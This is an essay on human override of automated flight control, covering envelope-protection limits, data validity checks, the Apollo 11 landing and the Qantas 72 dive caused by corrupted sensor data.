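# Human override of automated flight control: the case for it and its weak points

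## How pilots and automation share control, and the argument for override

Computers control an airliner for most of each flight. The two pilots set the computers' targets, watch what the aircraft does and take over when they need to. An override is any action the pilots take that stops, replaces or outweighs the automation's commands, from pressing the autopilot disconnect button to switching off a flight computer.

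Hiram Maxim patented a stabilising device in 1891, before anyone had made a powered flight, and by the 1930s autopilots were considered essential for long-distance flying, according to Charles Billings's NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Since then, pilots' work has moved from handling the aircraft towards supervising the automation. *Trust but Verify* (Hemant Bhana, 2010) describes pilots who judge a solution the computer has worked out, then either stop the automation or let it continue.

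One argument for keeping such a supervisor aboard is that a computer can take in a wrong value, pass all of its own tests and fly the aircraft by that value, while a person in the cockpit may see that the result makes no sense. The strength of this argument depends on how often pilots notice such errors, what they do next, and how often they intervene when nothing is wrong.

### The layers of automation

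The top layer is the flight management computer. Before departure, the pilots use a keypad to enter the route as a series of waypoints, and the computer works out the flight path and speeds. It sends these as targets to the layer below and does not move any control surface itself.

That next layer consists of the autopilot, which steers the aircraft onto a heading, altitude or path, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. Their targets can come from the flight management computer or from knobs pilots turn on a panel under the windscreen. The automation's mode determines what it controls and which targets it follows. For example, the autothrottle holds a speed in one mode and leaves the engines at idle during a descent in another. Newer aircraft have many modes, and crews can be wrong about which one is active or what it will do. This mode confusion contributed to the crashes of Turkish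 Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214.

On newer aircraft, the bottom layer is the fly-by-wire computers. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* explains that in an older aircraft the pilot's column, pedals and levers move cables and hydraulic valves. In a fly-by-wire aircraft they send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far each control surface should move. Billings points out that even manual flight in such an aircraft goes through one or more computers. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and flies by hand is therefore still using the third layer, though no longer the upper two.

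Each layer of automation relieves the pilots of some manual work and gives them something else to monitor. Billings calls this a paradox of automation. Observers had found that automation may reduce workload in cruise, when it is already low, and increase it during climbs and descents near airports, when it is already high. He left open whether this effect was inherent in automation or a result of clumsy interfaces.

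Overriding the upper two layers is mechanically simple. When a controller changes the landing runway at short notice, the crew can switch to a basic mode, select a heading and an altitude on the panel, and reprogram the computer when they have time, as SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* recommends. The autopilot and the autothrottle each have a disconnect switch, so the pilot can fly the aircraft or set the thrust by hand. But Billings warns that using less automation may also remove some of the protection that the full configuration provides.

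Pilots can override only what they are aware of the automation doing, and cockpits differ in how they show this. In older aircraft, the two control yokes were linked to each other and to the autopilot, so pilots could feel them move whenever it steered. The A320's sidesticks do not move with the autopilot, and its thrust levers stay still while the automatic system changes the thrust. Its pilots have to read from displays what they would have felt through the controls of an older aircraft. Billings reported widespread concern about this among pilots and operators, but less among the airlines that flew the A320, and found no clear evidence yet that either design was better.

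### Hard limits and soft limits

Fly-by-wire made envelope protection practical: software that resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside set limits of speed, attitude or angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When it grows too large the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift. (A stall in this sense has nothing to do with the engines.)

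The Airbus has hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed. A pilot who holds the A320's sidestick fully back gets the largest angle of attack the software permits, and the software also caps the load on the wings at 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Aviation Today (1999) reported that warnings go off and the controls grow heavier as the pilot nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. The same article gave the standard argument for this design, which is that a pilot about to hit a mountain can pull 5 g if that is what it takes to miss it. It also quoted Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who had compared the two designs for the Air Line Pilots Association and who said the structure may be damaged at 3.8 g. By his figure, the Airbus limit keeps pilots from using the performance available between 2.5 and 3.8 g.

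The case for hard limits uses the same example of a pilot trying to clear a mountainside. With soft limits, a frightened pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and may pull hard enough to stall the aircraft or break a wing. Hard limits let the pilot pull the stick all the way back at once, while the software finds the most the aircraft can safely do. Airbus (2023) says, roughly, that the limits are meant to give the best performance and control authority with the least risk of over-controlling, losing control of or overstressing the aircraft.

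Accident figures do not show whether hard or soft limits are safer. In another article from that year, Airbus (2023) credited the latest generations of airliners, which have envelope protection, with an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents. That is a manufacturer's figure, and newer aircraft are better in other ways too. It also covers both kinds of limit, because the article counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the protected types. The figure does suggest that some restraint on pilots' inputs prevents many crashes, and anyone arguing for human authority has to account for that.

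This disagreement among designers began with fighters. Billings recounts that the American F-16 had hard limits, which its pilot could not exceed, while the Soviet MiG-29 let its pilot go further, though its handling worsened. The chief test pilot at Mikoyan, the MiG's maker, conceded that an air force might not prefer the softer approach, but held that it let pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner that entered service in 1990, also took the softer approach, letting pilots override its protections by applying extra force to the controls. Billings thought hard limits gave ultimate command to designers instead of pilots. He admitted that emergencies requiring pilots to exceed the limits are so rare that evidence for either approach is difficult to obtain.

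The contrast between Airbus and Boeing can be overstated. In *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a reader writing as an airline pilot argued that all jets have systems that warn or resist the pilot at the edges of the flight envelope. According to the reader, Airbus has slightly more of these systems and sets them to trigger slightly earlier, and both makers' aircraft automatically reduce thrust in an overspeed.

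The Airbus limits do not always apply. They are part of what the company calls normal law and remain in place after any single failure, but some combinations of failures switch the aircraft to alternate law, which has fewer protections, or direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick without them. Below direct law is a mechanical backup. On the A320 it consists of the rudder and the stabiliser trim, which the crew use to keep the aircraft under control while they restore the computers. Pilots therefore gain authority when the system is working least well, and Airbus notes that in alternate law they must keep the aircraft's limits in mind themselves.

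Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* says that Airbus pilots cannot select direct law manually, but according to Billings, they can remove normal law's limits by turning off parts of the flight control computer system. Both can be true, because an aircraft can have switches for the computers without having a selector for the law. The difference between soft and hard limits matters in practice when false data trigger a protection. With soft limits, the pilot can start by pulling harder, but with hard limits, that may achieve nothing until someone has worked out which computers to switch off.

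### Valid data and reasonable data

False data can get that far because the machine's tests and a pilot's common sense check different things. Engineers call data valid when the unit that sends them has run its own tests and marked them as good. Data are reasonable when they fit what one would expect from physics, the other instruments or the situation.

A sensor can pass its self-test and still send a wrong value. An angle-of-attack sensor, for example, has a small vane on the side of the nose that lines up with the airflow, and a device behind it that turns the vane's position into an electrical signal. The self-test checks the power supply, the wiring and whether the signal is within the range the device can produce. Suppose a bird has bent the vane. The electronics still work, so the test passes and the sensor sends an angle of 40 degrees, marked valid, while the aircraft climbs steadily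 at 250 knots. An airliner's wing stalls at well under 20 degrees, so a steady climb at 40 is impossible, and a pilot who looks at the speed, the attitude and the horizon can tell that the value is wrong.

Besides self-tests, designers fit two or three units and compare them. Billings describes triplex systems that vote continuously and exclude any unit that disagrees with the others. Voting does not catch an error that all the units share, as when three vanes freeze at the same angle. The crews of most aircraft of his day learned of a problem only when units disagreed or failed, so a shared error would have reached the controls without warning.

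Software can also check whether an entry is reasonable. Billings suggested that, for an aircraft in the eastern hemisphere, the computer could query a waypoint with a west longitude between two with east longitudes, which is probably a slip even though each entry is well formed. This weakens the case for the human check more than its defenders tend to admit, because any test of reasonableness that an engineer can write down beforehand can go into the software and run on every flight without lapses of attention. Pilots are still needed to catch errors that nobody foresaw and to judge cases where an odd value might be right. In Billings's example of such a case, a crew that starts to depressurise the cabin by hand has most likely made a mistake but may be clearing smoke, so he wanted the machine to ask for confirmation instead of refusing.

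Pilots can also check information that the main computers do not use. According to a *Flight International* editorial on FlightGlobal's website, every airliner carries standby instruments with their own sensors and power. These show little more than attitude, altitude, heading and speed, but that should be enough to keep the aircraft stable and to reveal many false readings elsewhere.

### Final authority in law, and Billings's case

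ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024), which contains the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules of the air, gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". That pilot is responsible for the aircraft's operation whether or not he or she is handling the controls, and may depart from the rules where safety makes this absolutely necessary. American law is nearly the same. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3), from the continuously updated online version of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes that pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on it.

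Neither provision requires a manufacturer to build controls that carry out every pilot command. The rule for airline captains, 14 CFR 121.533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), grants full authority "without limitation" but adds "over other crewmembers and their duties", so it concerns authority among people. An A320 captain has the same final authority as a 777 captain but still cannot pull 3 g in normal law.

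Billings tried to turn the legal position into a principle of design. He argued that pilots must be in command because they bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. To be in command they must be involved, which requires that they be informed. They must be able to monitor the automation because it can fail, and its normal behaviour must be predictable so that they can recognise a failure. He added that the automation should monitor the pilots, because they can fail too, and that pilots need to know what the automation is set to do, while the automation needs information about what the pilots intend. He concluded that automation should stay subordinate and take command only in situations defined beforehand, which leaves room for systems that overrule pilots.

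The first step is the weakest. Regulators assign responsibility, and they could assign it elsewhere. The principle that responsibility and authority belong together is a good reason not to blame captains for what they could not control, but it does not show that captains save aircraft.

Billings's second argument was a factual one, that aircraft and their computers, especially digital systems, fail in ways nobody predicted. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies from past experience when a problem is new. Computers, he wrote, could do this only in narrow and well-understood domains, and no machine then built could cope with such variety in real time. That last claim describes the technology of 1991. His cases, an engine that burst on a United DC-10 in 1989 and a fuselage that failed on an Aloha Airlines 737, were breakdowns of the aircraft itself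 and obvious to everyone aboard. They are grounds for having pilots, but the override argument also requires that pilots reject false outputs that look normal, and these cases provide little evidence of that.

Billings also cited figures that favor automation. Human error contributed to roughly two-thirds of airline accidents, and the highly automated Boeing 757 and 767 had one fatal accident between them in about ten years of service. He worried that automation could push pilots out of the work while leaving them answerable for the result, but he never claimed that it made flying more dangerous overall. He considered management by consent as one remedy. Under this arrangement, the automation waits for approval before each new phase of flight. The A320, for instance, will not begin a programmed descent from cruise until a pilot acts. Under management by exception, which is more common, the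 automation proceeds unless somebody objects, so a pilot's failure to notice an action has the same effect as approving it.

### The chain and its inequality

For an override to save a flight, several things have to happen in order. A fault arises that would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted, and the automated checks miss it. The crew notices the fault and identifies the right response in time to carry it out. Then the controls have to work, and the pilot has to be able to use them.

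The most obvious way for override to fail is that the pilot doesn't notice the problem. According to SKYbrary's account of cockpit automation, people are particularly poor at monitoring for long periods, and pilots who always fly with the autothrottle engaged can quickly lose the habit of scanning the speed. Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at one large airline and found many who tried to counter this. Some spoke every mode change aloud. One treated the automation as a bad copilot, and another checked at each waypoint whether the computer's arrival times and fuel figures were reasonable. But these habits are self-reported, and one respondent, a check captain with 36 years in jets, wrote that most of the pilots he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data at all.

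Pilots who notice something odd may still trust the automation. The *Flight International* editorial says that most pilots will correct a first officer's mistake, but few act as decisively against a computer, and some trust the computer even when physical evidence contradicts it. Surprise makes it harder to respond, because an unexpected need for manual override can trigger startle, a brief involuntary reaction that disrupts thought and movement. SKYbrary also says that pilots who depend on automation tend to keep using part of it when they would do better to drop it altogether.

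The hard limits described above may prevent a pilot from acting, and so may a lack of practice at flying by hand. Of the 105 pilots who answered Bhana's open question about automation, a third raised the decay of traditional flying skills. Most of the sample (85.3%) said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed.

Against all this stands the harm that crews do by intervening when they should have left things alone. The argument for override then comes down to an inequality:

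f × n × d × a > h

Here f is the rate of otherwise fatal faults that pass the machine's checks, n is the probability that the crew notices such a fault, d is the probability that it decides rightly once it has noticed, and a is the probability that it acts effectively once it has decided. The product on the left is the rate at which overrides save flights. On the right, h is the rate at which crews wreck sound flights by intervening. Sound flights must include those with a minor fault that would have landed safely without intervention, because otherwise neither side would count the harm done by intervening in them.

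As an invented example, let f be 2 per million flights, n = 0.8, d = 0.7, a = 0.9 and h = 0.5 per million. The left side is 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 1.0 per million, against 0.5. Override saves about twice as many flights as it loses, for a net gain of roughly one flight in every two million. Even though each link works most of the time, the crew rescues only about half of the threatened flights. If n fell to 0.4, as it might if pilots grew used to automation that almost never fails, the left side would be 0.504 and the net gain would shrink to one flight in 250 million. With n below about 0.4, passengers would be safer if the crew could not override the automation.

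Halving f weakens the case for override as much as halving n does. If engineers remove half of the undetected faults, flying becomes safer, but the benefit of letting pilots overrule the automation also halves, which weakens the case for override unless h falls too. The probabilities are also averages over very different emergencies. A crew may have an hour to spot a wrong waypoint but only a few seconds to spot a false nose-down command near the ground, so a value of n from the first kind of case is a poor guide to the second.

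Both automation and pilots have shut down working engines by mistake. Automatic feathering turns the propeller blades of a failed engine edge-on to the air to reduce drag just after take-off. Billings records several accidents in which such systems shut down engines that were working perfectly. But a switch that lets a crew stop a faulty machine also lets them stop a working one by mistake. Billings records an accident at Los Angeles in which the system had dealt with the failed engine and the pilots then shut down the good one. On at least two other occasions, pilots cut off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engined airliner shortly after take-off, thinking that they were operating the electronic engine controls.

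The terms are hard to estimate, and the benefits of override are harder to estimate than its harms. If a crew wrecks a sound aircraft, the crash is investigated and enters the accident record, but if a crew disconnects an autopilot that has begun to follow a false signal and lands safely, there may be only an incident report, or nothing. Accident counts therefore tend to understate the value of override, and they can't show by how much.

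## Apollo: a crew that checked the computer's data before it was used

Successful overrides of automation on airliners leave few records, but the Apollo 11 landing left a full one, and its planned procedure included a human check of the computer's data. On 20 July 1969, about five minutes into their descent to the Moon, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin had two altitude figures that differed by more than half a mile. The computer of their lunar module, Eagle, was using one to steer and could not use the other, which came from a radar, until the crew allowed it.

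### Two altitudes and a limit

The computer estimated altitude by starting from a known point and adding up changes in the craft's attitude and velocity, which gyroscopes and accelerometers sensed, so small errors accumulated. *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), an annotated transcript, includes Armstrong's explanation that aircraft of the time used an altimeter to keep similar systems stable, whereas an uncorrected error in three dimensions keeps growing. The landing radar measured the distance to the surface directly, though Armstrong recalled that it wasn't really reliable above about 30,000 feet.

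Navigation errors were too large for a safe descent without the radar, according to *Apollo Experience Report* (Bennett, 1972), a NASA account of how the descent was planned and flown. If the computer's altitude estimate fell to 10,000 feet before the computer had used any radar altitude data, the crew had to abort.

A bad radar altitude could also be dangerous. The guidance program repeatedly compared the craft's estimated position and velocity with its targets for the end of the phase, calculated the acceleration needed to reach them in the time left, and set the engine's thrust and direction to match. Any change in the estimated altitude therefore soon changed the flight path. If the radar altitude was far above the estimate, the guidance program would steer the craft down quickly to get back to its target. The craft might then be sinking so fast that, in an abort, the ascent engine could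 not stop it before it hit the surface.

The crew and the controllers in Houston therefore looked first at the difference between the two:

Δh = radar altitude − computer's altitude

Bennett describes a limit on Δh that varied with altitude and was much wider than the expected navigation errors. If Δh exceeded the limit, the crew would reject the radar data and abort. A negative Δh, which meant the craft was lower than the computer's estimate, could not cause a dive. In that case, the craft only had to be high enough and descending slowly enough to abort safely.

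The astronauts worked the computer from a keypad, using numbered "verbs" for actions and "nouns" for data. NASA's description of the keypad lists Verb 57 as the command to take in landing-radar data. According to Eyles's *LGC Astronaut Interfaces During Landing Luminary 1C*, a crew guide to a slightly later version of the software, Verb 57 displayed the difference between the radar's altitude and the computer's, and the astronaut pressed PROCEED when it looked "reasonable". The computer then began correcting its altitude, and the crew could watch the difference shrink towards zero. Verb 58 shut the radar data out again. Norton (1970) records a later change that moved the difference to the main descent display, so crews no longer had to call up a separate one. It flashed while the computer was excluding the radar data.

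### The check on Apollo 11

Armstrong began the descent with the windows facing the Moon and had to turn the craft over before the radar could pick up the surface. The turn was slow because he had left a switch at 5 degrees per second when the checklist called for 25. He noticed and corrected the setting, and the radar locked on at a slightly lower altitude than planned.

Aldrin then reported that the altitude light was out and that "Delta-H is minus 2,900". The light going out meant that the radar data was now valid in the sense used earlier. People had to judge whether a gap of 2,900 feet was reasonable. Armstrong asked whether Houston, which received the computer's readings by telemetry, was looking at the difference, and Houston confirmed that it was. A computer alarm interrupted them, but Armstrong still said "Let's incorporate". According to Bennett's timeline, the crew enabled the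 radar updates 54 seconds after the data became valid, and within 30 seconds the difference had fallen to 100 feet.

The gap was about 2,800 feet according to NASA's mission report, reprinted in History Moments (2011), and 2,200 feet according to Bennett, who says that variations in the terrain could easily account for it. Either way, the craft was lower than the computer's estimate, which is the safer direction for an update.

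The crew was right to accept the radar data. The radar had no fault for them to catch, so the episode can't show how reliably astronauts would have rejected a false reading. A program could also have compared Δh with the limit by itself, though Jones notes that the computer had very little memory. But a program could not have determined from two altitudes alone which one was wrong. For velocity, controllers on the ground had three sources. They compared the main guidance system, the backup system and tracking from Earth, and looked for the one that disagreed with the other two.

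Conditions for human judgement were still unusually good. The crew knew when the check would come, because planners expected the first update at about 39,000 feet, give or take 5,000. They had an agreed limit for the gap between the two altitudes, so they did not have to choose one under pressure. The radar worked on a different principle from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, so drift in those instruments could not corrupt both altitudes. The controllers saw the same numbers and had fewer other things to do. In terms of the previous section's inequality, the procedure made n, the probability of noticing, close to 1, and acting took one key press. It was also what Billings called management by consent, because the computer did not use the radar data until someone approved them.

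### The alarms

The alarm that interrupted the check, code 1202, was much harder for the crew to judge. Aldrin, who was responsible for the craft's systems, later said he had been "very much in the dark" about it. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) counts five such alarms during the landing and attributes them to an overloaded computer. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) reports that a fault in the connection to the rendezvous radar, a separate radar for finding the command module, was using about 13% of the computer's time. The software restarted and gave priority to the important work, including guidance.

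Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance specialist in Houston, judged that the landing could go on. In the final simulation before the mission, Mission Control had needlessly aborted a landing over a 1201 alarm, and Aldrin recalled that the flight director, Gene Kranz, told his people to study such alarms. That abort belongs on the h side of the inequality, where crews or controllers intervene in a sound flight. Without that rehearsal, Houston might have made the same mistake with *Eagle*.

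One of the crew's checks may have helped to cause the alarms. Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's transcript, explains that the crew had used the rendezvous radar for a ranging test after an earlier engine burn, one of several checks known as "confidence builders". Armstrong later moved the radar's switch from automatic tracking to another setting, which Fjeld says led to the overload. Fjeld thinks Armstrong was following his training. NASA dropped the confidence builders from later flights. According to Fjeld, Bennett thought the small gain in confidence was not worth the trouble they had caused.

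The alarms also distracted the crew from the altitude check. Aldrin noticed they seemed to come when he had a particular display up, and Houston told him it would monitor Δh for the crew.

### Armstrong takes over

While the windows still faced the surface, Armstrong had timed known landmarks as they passed. They came two or three seconds early, and each second early meant landing about a mile too far along the track. The computer's position was wrong by about three miles, and the radar altitude could not correct this error.

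Armstrong had noticed the error, but the crew could not correct it in flight. For Apollo 12, NASA added a way to send the crew a correction during the descent, and that mission made the first pinpoint landing. *Eagle* went on towards rough ground around West Crater, where some boulders were two to three metres across.

The designers had given the commander a way to change the landing point while the computer kept flying. The computer displayed an angle, and the commander sighted along that angle on a window scale to see where the craft was heading. He could then nudge the hand controller to move the target. Armstrong did not use this method. The alarms had kept his attention inside the cabin until the craft was below 2,000 feet, which left little time to study the ground. Bennett puts Armstrong's takeover at 410 feet.

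Even then, Armstrong had only partly manual control. He selected Program 66, in which he chose the craft's attitude and the computer fired the small thrusters to hold it. The computer also adjusted the main engine's thrust to maintain the rate of descent he chose. To cross the crater, he reduced the craft's backward tilt from about 18 degrees to about 5, so that less of the thrust slowed its forward motion. Program 67 also gave the pilot control of the throttle, but Bennett says crews would normally use it only if Program 66 failed.

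Aldrin read out altitude and speed from the computer all the way down. Armstrong said afterwards that he depended on these numbers more than he had expected, because he was not judging altitude by eye as well as he had hoped. Blowing dust made sideways motion hard to see, and the craft was still drifting left when it touched down.

The lunar module landed about 1,100 feet beyond and 400 feet to one side of where Bennett calculates an automatic descent would have ended. The engine burned 36 seconds longer than planned, and about 45 seconds of fuel remained. It is uncertain whether an automatic landing would have ended in a crash. Bennett says the craft first seemed to be heading short of the crater, then into the rocks beyond it. Fjeld argues that fuel sloshing in the tanks made the window scale almost useless, and that the computer's target was more than 500 feet from where Armstrong thought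 it was.

Armstrong had information that the computer lacked. The computer had no sensor that could recognise a boulder, so it would have flown to a bad site as accurately as to a good one. This was a strong reason to have a person choose the landing spot in 1969. It is weaker evidence that people notice false data, since Armstrong took over because of what he saw through the window.

### The Apollo 10 mode error

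Two months earlier, Apollo 10's crew had nearly lost control of their lunar module because of a switch. Tom Stafford and Gene Cernan took the module to within 50,000 feet of the Moon in a rehearsal that did not include a landing. They were to discard the descent stage and test the abort guidance system, the backup that would, in Cernan's words, "get us the hell out of there if unexpected trouble cropped up". AmericaSpace's *Down Among 'Em* (2019) reports that they had rehearsed the test a hundred times in the simulator but found it hard to hit the right switches in their bulky suits. Stafford was also looking into a possible electrical fault.

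The backup had an attitude hold mode, which kept the craft pointing where it was, and an automatic mode, which made it search for the command module (Space Rocket History, *Apollo 10*). In the usual account, given by Obviousman (2009) on a space-history forum, Cernan had already moved the switch from automatic to attitude hold. Stafford, not knowing this, moved the switch back to automatic while thinking he was selecting attitude hold. The craft began to gyrate wildly, and the crew had to bring it back under control.

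This account is second-hand, and the poster was asking other readers to help clarify the details. If it is right, the cause was mode confusion, not false data. The backup threw the craft about because it was doing what automatic mode was meant to do. Both men meant to put the switch in the same position, and it would have ended up there if only one of them had moved it. On Apollo 11, Aldrin read the altitude difference aloud, and Armstrong and Houston both responded before anyone let the computer use the data. Stafford apparently moved the switch without such an exchange, and the craft reacted at once.

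### Engineering need or professional standing

Armstrong's takeover was less of a departure from the plan than it may sound. Aldrin said they had intended to switch to manual control at about 500 feet anyway. Bennett's planners had shaped the last part of the descent so that a pilot could take over, and had set aside fuel for moving the landing point and for hovering. But they had also provided Program 65, which would have brought the craft straight down automatically. According to notes from a lecture Eyles gave at MIT, NASA was looking for a balance between leaving everything to the computer and making astronauts constantly check readouts and adjust.

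Historians have asked how far that balance reflected what pilots wanted rather than what the landing required. David Mindell's *Digital Apollo* (2008), the best-known treatment, places the landings in a longer argument over the role of pilots, in which test pilots valued direct control partly because their professional identity rested on it. Armstrong joked about this. Bennett quotes him telling the Society of Experimental Test Pilots in September 1969 that he had insisted on his "God-given right to be wishy-washy" in choosing a landing spot.

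The later missions give Mindell's reading some support. After Pete Conrad had trouble stopping his horizontal motion on Apollo 12, the MIT programmers added a mode that would do this automatically and let the pilot switch easily between manual and automatic control. Fjeld says that none of the commanders who had the new mode ever used it. A person had to choose a landing spot among the craters by eye, but the computer could cancel the sideways drift, which Armstrong had found difficult to do himself.

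A commander might also reasonably hesitate to hand over the final seconds to a system that relied on the landing radar, which lost the surface twice in *Eagle*'s last minute and a half. Bennett, however, had expected such dropouts and says they caused no problem. Habit probably mattered too. When Aldrin asked whether one could give control back to the computer to stop a drift, Armstrong said he had not practised flying that way and compared it to cruise control, which drivers use more once they are used to it. All six Apollo crews that reached the surface landed by hand, so there is no automatic landing to compare theirs with.

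## Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230: flight computers that acted on corrupted data

Apollo 11's crew checked the radar's altitude against another before they let the computer use it. An airliner's flight control computers take in new data many times a second, so software has to compare the values, and the pilots never see most of them. On 7 October 2008, this software let a false angle of attack through on a Qantas Airbus A330, and the aircraft dived twice over the Indian Ocean. On 30 October 2025, a computer fault put a JetBlue A320 into a much smaller dive. The Qantas crew had noticed two minutes beforehand that some of their data was wrong, but neither crew had a real chance of stopping the first dive.

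### A false value marked as valid

Qantas 72, an A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The A330 has three identical air-data units, which turn readings from fuselage sensors into airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other values. Each unit has its own angle-of-attack vane and also measures the aircraft's attitude and motion. All three send their values to three primary flight control computers, one of which acts as master and calculates the commands for the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down.

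At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending short bursts of false values, or spikes. After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), that the unit's processor had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, the unit sent out altitude data labelled as angle of attack.

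The unit had self-tests for almost every failure its designers had thought of, but none for a wrong label, so it marked the false air data as valid. It did flag its attitude and motion data as invalid, so the crew got a fault message about those but none about the air data that was about to make the aircraft dive.

The ATSB knew of only three cases of this failure in over 128 million hours of operation. Two occurred in the same unit on the same aircraft, and Qantas 72 was the only case in which the aircraft dived.

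### How the angle got through

The flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set threshold for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. But a false reading can move the elevators in much less than a second, so Airbus also needed a way to handle short spikes.

For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, which one bad value can't shift far. Airbus did not use the median for angle of attack because of where the vanes are. Vane 1 is on the left of the nose, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even though the left vane is correct.

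The computers therefore used the average of the values from units 1 and 2 and limited how fast this average could change. If either value differed too much from the median of all three units, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. When the hold ended, they took one new average without comparing the three units or limiting the change, then returned to the normal rules.

The table shows how these rules handle two spikes. The angles come from Airbus's simulation of the first dive, in which the true angle was 2.3 degrees, but Unit 3's readings and the length of the first spike are only examples.

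| Time (seconds) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Angle used | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Average of units 1 and 2 |
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Unit 1 is far from the median, so the hold begins |
| 0.5 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Hold continues; the first spike has ended |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 26° | Hold ends; one unchecked average |
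| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Just under 26°, falling | Average again, with limited change |

At 1.2 seconds the average was (50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2, or about 26 degrees. An A330 normally flies at an angle of attack between 1 and 10 degrees, so 26 was implausible in level cruise, and two of the three units showed much lower angles. The median was still 2.3. A second spike that ended before the hold ran out would have had no effect, and one that began later would have started a new hold. Because neither spike lasted a full second, the computers never rejected unit 1.

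The limit on the rate of change, which Airbus had included to filter out sudden false values, then prolonged the error. Once the second spike ended, the limit let the false angle fall only gradually. In the simulation, the angle stayed at 26 degrees for about 0.4 seconds, but the nose-down commands lasted about 1.8 seconds, mostly because of the limit.

Two functions responded to the false angle of attack. Envelope protection moved the elevators 4 degrees to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. Another function, which compensates for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees. The flight recorder showed the total of 10 degrees.

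### The two dives

Captain Kevin Sullivan already knew something was wrong with his instruments. The autopilot had disconnected automatically two seconds after the spikes began, and his airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, but he saw no other sign that the aircraft was near a stall or flying too fast. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. He tried the second autopilot but disconnected it after 15 seconds, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. The first officer, Peter Lipsett, was on a rest break, and Sullivan had the second officer call him back.

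This was the kind of reasonableness check that defenders of human override have in mind, and Sullivan got it right. It didn't help, because the flight control computers, which keep working when the autopilot is off, were still using unit 1's data after he had stopped. The A330 did not display angle of attack to its pilots, and none of the fault messages indicated a problem with the flight controls. A button on the overhead panel would have switched off unit 1's air data, but the fault light above it was not lit, and the crew had no reason to press it.

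At 12:42:27 the nose dropped, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. Sullivan pulled the stick back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about 1.8 seconds. It fell 150 feet in the first two seconds and 690 feet in all before he could climb back. Vertical acceleration near the middle of the aircraft reached −0.8 g, which threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling.

Flight Safety Australia reports that Sullivan first pulled the stick fully back, then released it and made small nose-up inputs until the aircraft responded. He credited his training as a US Navy fighter pilot and thought most pilots would not have let go. By the ATSB's account, the stick had no influence until the false angle had fallen far enough, so releasing it cannot have ended the dive. But it may have prevented a sharp pitch-up when control returned, while people were still falling back into the cabin.

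The second dive came at 12:45:08, while the crew worked through fault messages. The nose went 3.5 degrees down, the aircraft lost 400 feet, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. To reproduce this dive, Airbus had to simulate at least four spikes and two holds.

It was gentler because the aircraft changed from normal law to alternate law on the way down, which removed the stall protection and left only the 6-degree compensation. The crew did not choose this change. Each flight control computer has two channels that do the same calculation and compare results. The channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and got different results, so one computer after another failed its self-check until none could run normal law.

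At least 110 passengers and nine crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts undone. They and the people on their feet had far more injuries, and worse ones, than those who were strapped in. In terms of the first section's inequality, Sullivan noticed the bad data and chose the right response to the dive, but the probability that he could act effectively was zero for those 1.8 seconds.

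### Flying on amid false warnings

The crew could not silence the stall and overspeed warnings, which continued until the end of the flight. Fault messages scrolled past faster than the pilots could deal with them. A crew that believed the stall warning would have pushed the nose down while injured people lay in the aisles. Sullivan disregarded the warnings, flew by hand on the standby instruments, and disconnected the automatic thrust in case the false air data affected the engines.

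The pilots never found the cause. They did not know that switching off unit 1 would end the spikes, and neither did the engineers at the airline's maintenance centre in Sydney, whom Lipsett called by satellite phone. The engineers noticed that the aircraft's fault messages all involved unit 1, but at first had no action to recommend. They later suggested switching off flight control computer 3. The crew did so, but the warnings continued. Because the automatic trim had stopped working, the pilots also thought the aircraft was in direct law when it was in alternate law.

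The crew still made good decisions without a diagnosis. They expected another dive, and after learning that people in the cabin were hurt, they headed for Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. Sullivan descended cautiously in wide turns, and the crew tested the controls while still above 10,000 feet. Further faults prevented them from loading a satellite-guided approach, so he flew a long, straight visual approach and landed at 13:32, 47 minutes after the second dive. Slowing down had also removed the remaining cause of false dives, because the 6-degree compensation operated only above Mach 0.65.

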